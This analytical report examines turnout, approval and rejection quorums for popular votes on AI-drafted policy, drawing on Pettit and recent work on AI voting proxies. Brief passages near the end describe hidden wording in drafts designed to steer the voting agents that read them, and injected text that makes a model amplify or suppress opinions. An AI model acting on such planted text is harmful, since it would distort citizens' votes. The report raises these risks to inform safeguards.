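A government could have an AI system draft policies and ask citizens to approve or reject them. It would have to choose between a ratification vote and a popular veto, and then set a threshold. Slovenia uses a popular veto for laws that parliament writes.

Researchers have begun to test AI drafting. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) reports on AI agents that drafted legal rules in debates. The agents produced a set of basic constitutional provisions, varied proposals around them, and a list of articles that humans would have to settle. The paper leaves open who sets the task for such debates, but says this must be decided before AI can make its own law.

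### Citizens as editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, gives citizens two roles. As authors, they push government, mainly through elections, to find policies that serve reasons everyone accepts as relevant to public decisions. As editors, they contest decisions they did not make, to stop policies that serve only a majority or an elite.

Pettit compares the second role to a newspaper editor's, who controls what appears in three ways. She has interventional control when she rejects or amends an article, and inhibitory control when writers censor themselves because they expect her to object. She also has virtual control over articles she leaves alone, and she shares responsibility for them because she could have stepped in.

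All of this depends on the editor being able to reject an article. If a threshold is too high for citizens ever to reach, they cannot stop a draft, and the drafter has no reason to anticipate their objections. Their silence then no longer makes them responsible for the result. Pettit does not discuss thresholds, but this follows from his account.

One of Pettit's historical examples is close to a vote on AI drafts. James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican, proposed that a small senate should put forward laws and a larger popular assembly should accept or reject them. But the citizens Pettit calls editors mostly work by argument, taking complaints individually or in groups to courts, tribunals and ombudsmen. A popular veto depends only on the number of votes, and a person whom a policy harms unfairly may have few others on her side.

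Pettit also opposes government by referendum, because majority votes on linked questions can contradict each other. Suppose a third of voters want a new bus network and a tax to pay for it. Another third want the network but think existing funds will cover it. The rest do not want the network but agree it would require the tax. Two thirds then support the network, two thirds agree that it requires the tax, and two thirds reject the tax. An AI system could draft a new package to resolve the contradiction, but it would have to decide what the voters meant. Pettit notes that giving an interpretative body this task would take power away from the people.

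### What authors have proposed and feared

The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, expects AI to make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent. Until now, a group has needed lawyers to write a text that could survive judicial review, and an organisation to collect signatures. Altman argues that a language model can draft the text in seconds, and campaign software can send volunteers to the people most likely to sign. He fears that voters will decide without a shared debate because each will receive personalised messages. In his fictional example, set in 2029, an AI-driven campaign wins 58% of the vote for mass deportations in a European country.

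Altman proposes labels on AI-generated political content, liability for fake grassroots campaigns, independent audits, and a compulsory cooling-off period between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote. He mentions thresholds only as hurdles to reaching the ballot. Florida's 60% rule would have stopped the initiative in his story, but it would also stop one that won 58% of the vote after an honest campaign. The Council of Europe's code recommends using signatures to test public interest, but if Altman is right about signatures, they become a weaker test.

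Others want AI to help citizens vote. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes an assistant that learns a voter's political views and advises her on ballot questions. With that help, ballots could contain hundreds of questions. More speculatively, the assistant could vote on her behalf and consult her only when it could not work out her position. The article warns that such proxies could misjudge their users, favour the views of the company that built them or be hacked. People who left politics to them might also lose the habit of forming their own views.

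*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes further and proposes giving every citizen an agent that votes on every bill. Lavi worries about manipulation of the public and the agents, the secrecy of the vote, and whether leaders with the power to build such a system would give that power up. Lavi does not propose thresholds, but notes that constitutions protect certain values by being hard to change, and that the model would need separate mechanisms, which are left unspecified, for legislative decisions of different orders.

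Researchers call these ideas augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested how well language models can predict people's choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. After training on half the volunteers, the best model correctly predicted 76.7% of the other half's choices. All six models predicted the choices of liberals better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of graduates better than those of non-graduates.

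Blockchain organisations already let members vote online, but turnout is often low. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) suggests that AI agents could vote in these organisations according to preferences their owners set in advance. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that simulate the effects of changing quorum thresholds. It found systems that recommend new voting rules mentioned only in vendors' material, and could not verify that anyone had deployed one.

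None of these works recommends a turnout or majority requirement for votes on AI-drafted policy, and there may be no published study of the question. The examples below apply the formulas from earlier sections to invented cases. The reasoning is this report's own, except where the text names a source.

### A routine vote with 15% turnout

Suppose an AI system produces so many drafts that only 15% of registered voters take part in a typical vote. The figure is a guess. Turnout in Swiss federal votes averaged 47% from 2011 to 2024, according to *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026). Local votes on smaller matters can have much lower turnout. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes one in the Swiss town of Aarau in which 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people, about 12%, took part.

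In a country with 1,000,000 registered voters, 150,000 would vote, too few to meet a 50% participation quorum, so the default would always stand. Drafts that needed ratification would fail even if all 150,000 people voted Yes, and drafts that stood unless citizens rejected them would take effect even if all 150,000 voted No. The smallest blocking votes calculated earlier imply that opponents would need at least a quarter of the electorate to stop such a draft.

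A 10% rejection quorum would make a veto possible but difficult. Opponents would need 100,000 No votes, which is two thirds of the votes at this turnout. Without a quorum, just over 75,000 would be enough. A draft with 99,000 votes against it and 51,000 for it would therefore survive only because of the quorum. The table shows the share of votes opponents would need at other turnouts.

| Turnout | No quorum | 10% rejection quorum | 20% rejection quorum | 50% participation quorum |
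|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Majority | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 12% | Majority | 83% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 15% | Majority | 67% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 30% | Majority | Majority | 67% | Impossible |
| 47% | Majority | Majority | Majority | Impossible |

Slovenia's 20% quorum would make a veto impossible at 15% turnout. A quorum that suits a few contested laws may therefore be far too high for many routine ones.

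The 150,000 voters would also be unlikely to resemble everyone else. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* notes that abstainers differ systematically from voters and that education is among the best predictors of turnout. People directly affected by a draft also have more reason to vote on it. Pettit's *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) points out that when a policy helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot, the few have a stronger incentive and a better opportunity to organise.

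Suppose a draft badly hurts 8% of an electorate of one million and everyone else gains slightly. Without a quorum, those 80,000 people can stop it unless at least as many supporters vote. Under a 10% rejection quorum, they cannot stop it on their own. This prevents a lobby from blocking a useful reform if the draft ends a subsidy to profitable firms, but it leaves a minority unprotected if the draft closes rural clinics. Because the quorum applies equally in both cases, a group of this size would still need the courts and tribunals on which Pettit's idea of contestation mainly relies.

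### When agents vote for nearly everyone

If personal agents voted for nearly everyone and turnout rose to 95%, one benefit could be fewer wins by a minority. In the simulations of repeated group decisions in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), a minority sometimes won because too many members of the majority were absent, but the majority always won when turnout was full.

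A 50% participation quorum would then rarely matter. Turnout would fall below it only if the agents of more than 450,000 people abstained, and a group that large could nearly win by voting. In a ratification vote, a boycott would help opponents only if the draft had between 475,000 and 500,000 supporters. The drafters of Italy's constitution expected an electorate much like this one.

However, agents would make a boycott easier to organise. Human opponents need a leader and some confidence that others will follow. Agents with a reliable forecast of the vote could follow a standing instruction to abstain whenever this would keep turnout below the quorum. If all opponents' agents did this, a draft would need Yes votes from half of the electorate.

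An approval quorum of 25% would have no effect, because a majority of 950,000 votes already requires more than 475,000. A 20% rejection quorum in a popular veto would also have no effect. Only a supermajority would still make a difference, since a 60% rule would require 570,000 votes.

Turnout would also no longer show how many people had studied a question or cared about it, and the proposal to use turnout to choose between citizens and parliament relies on that information. Lawmakers could recover some of it by counting only votes that the agents' owners had confirmed. If 150,000 people confirmed their agents' votes and the other 800,000 agents voted without asking their owners, meeting a 10% rejection quorum would again require two thirds of the confirmed votes. A law on voting agents would therefore have to define a vote cast, just as present laws have to specify how blank ballots are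 counted.

Random mistakes by the agents would also make a supermajority harder to reach, because they pull results towards an even split. Suppose each agent has a 76.7% chance of voting as its owner would, the best accuracy in Gudiño-Rosero's test. If 65% of people favour a draft, the expected Yes share is 0.65 × 0.767 + 0.35 × 0.233, or 58%, so the draft would fail a 60% threshold. About 69% of people would have to favour it for the expected Yes share to reach 60%.

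Uneven mistakes are worse, since they can change the winner even under a simple majority. If agents voted correctly for 80% of a draft's supporters but only 70% of its opponents, a draft with 45% support would win 52.5% of the votes. The gaps between political and educational groups in the Brazilian data make this a realistic concern. Those tests used models from 2023 and 2024 that had little information about each person beyond demographics. A newer agent that asked its owner questions would probably do better, but a small bias would still matter in a close vote. If one company's agents voted for 30% of the electorate and wrongly switched 5% of those votes from No to Yes, the margin would shift toward Yes by 30,000 votes per million voters.

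People might also let a single agent decide for many of them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) discusses liquid democracy, in which voters can pass their votes to others, who can pass them on again. In the experiments it reviews, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than they would have under simple majority voting. It warns that one capable agent could accumulate many users' votes.

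### The case for making rejection hard

A high threshold for rejection makes sense if the drafts are usually more reliable than the voters' judgement of them. Pettit's 2004 paper gives some reasons to distrust popular reactions, although it concerns elected politicians and does not mention AI. A single horrific crime can turn the public against a sentencing policy that works well overall. People may vote against legal, regulated brothels to express disapproval of prostitution, even if a ban would leave prostitutes in more danger. Pettit recommends giving such questions to expert and representative commissions under parliament's ultimate control. Someone who thinks an AI system could do a commission's work might also want to protect its drafts from rejection by a narrow majority on a low turnout.

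The argument depends on how reliable each side is. Suppose that voters correctly judge 70% of good drafts and 70% of bad ones, and reject every draft they judge bad. The table shows what share of the rejected drafts would really be bad.

| Share of drafts that are good | Share of rejections that stop a bad draft |
|---|---|
| 60% | 61% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 90% | 21% |

If the system writes good drafts more often than voters judge drafts correctly, most rejections are mistakes. How hard it should be to reject a draft also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 90% of drafts are good and voters judge drafts correctly about 70% of the time, rejections still do more good than harm when a bad draft causes at least about four times as much damage as losing a good one.

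The calculation assumes that a draft is either good or bad for everyone. Voters who disagree about a pension reform may have different interests, in which case it makes little sense to say that 70% of them judge correctly. The figures are also invented, and nobody should rely on the operators' word that the system is reliable. A threshold that voters can't reach would make its reliability harder to check, because voters could not reject any draft, good or bad.

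### The case against it

Whoever controls the drafting system decides what citizens vote on, and a high threshold for rejection adds to that power. In a simple example, voters' preferred policies are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100. Existing policy is at 20, and whoever controls the system wants 100. Each voter chooses whichever of the draft and the existing policy is closer to her own view, and the 15% who vote have the same spread of views as the rest.

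| Rule | Furthest draft that can take effect |
|---|---|
| Ratification, 10% approval quorum | About 46 |
| Simple majority, ratification or veto | About 80 |
| Veto, 10% rejection quorum | 100 |
| Veto, 50% participation quorum | 100 |

Even under a simple majority, the controller can move policy from 20 to about 80, well past the middle voter's preferred 50, because voters can choose only between the draft and the existing policy. Under the 10% rejection quorum, the controller can get everything it wants, because 60% of voters would oppose a draft at 100 but rejection takes two thirds of the votes at this turnout. If the same 10% quorum applied to a ratification vote, the controller could move policy only to about 46, because the draft would need two thirds of the votes in favour.

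The controller could also keep submitting new versions of a rejected policy, since AI makes them easy to draft. If each of ten versions had an independent 20% chance of surviving the vote, there would be an 89% chance that at least one survived. A waiting period before another vote on the same subject would limit this tactic, whatever the threshold.

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) object to letting AI systems make binding collective decisions. They argue that citizens cannot verify whether a language model has treated everyone's contributions equally, and that a model cannot answer for its output because it has no moral responsibility. They would use AI-written summaries of public opinion to inform political debate but not to replace decisions by voters and institutions. If citizens could block an AI-written draft only through a popular veto with an unreachable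 quorum, the draft would become binding without any such decision. To meet the objection on accountability, an elected official would have to set the system's task, adopt each draft and answer for it.

Personal agents might not provide an independent check. If one company supplied both the drafting system and most of the voting agents, it would in effect review its own drafts. A draft could also contain wording designed to influence the agents that read it. Gudiño-Rosero studied a similar weakness in AI-assisted deliberation, where an attacker can insert text that makes a model amplify some opinions or suppress others.

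These risks are greatest when a draft would change the drafting system's own powers or the rules for voting on its drafts. Lavi's suggestion of separate mechanisms for different kinds of decision could apply here. Routine drafts might take effect unless a simple majority or a modest rejection quorum stopped them, while drafts that expanded the system's powers would need ratification. With a 25% approval quorum, no such expansion could pass on a turnout of 15%. But if agents voted on behalf of nearly everyone, the quorum would have to count only votes that people had confirmed themselves to provide that protection.
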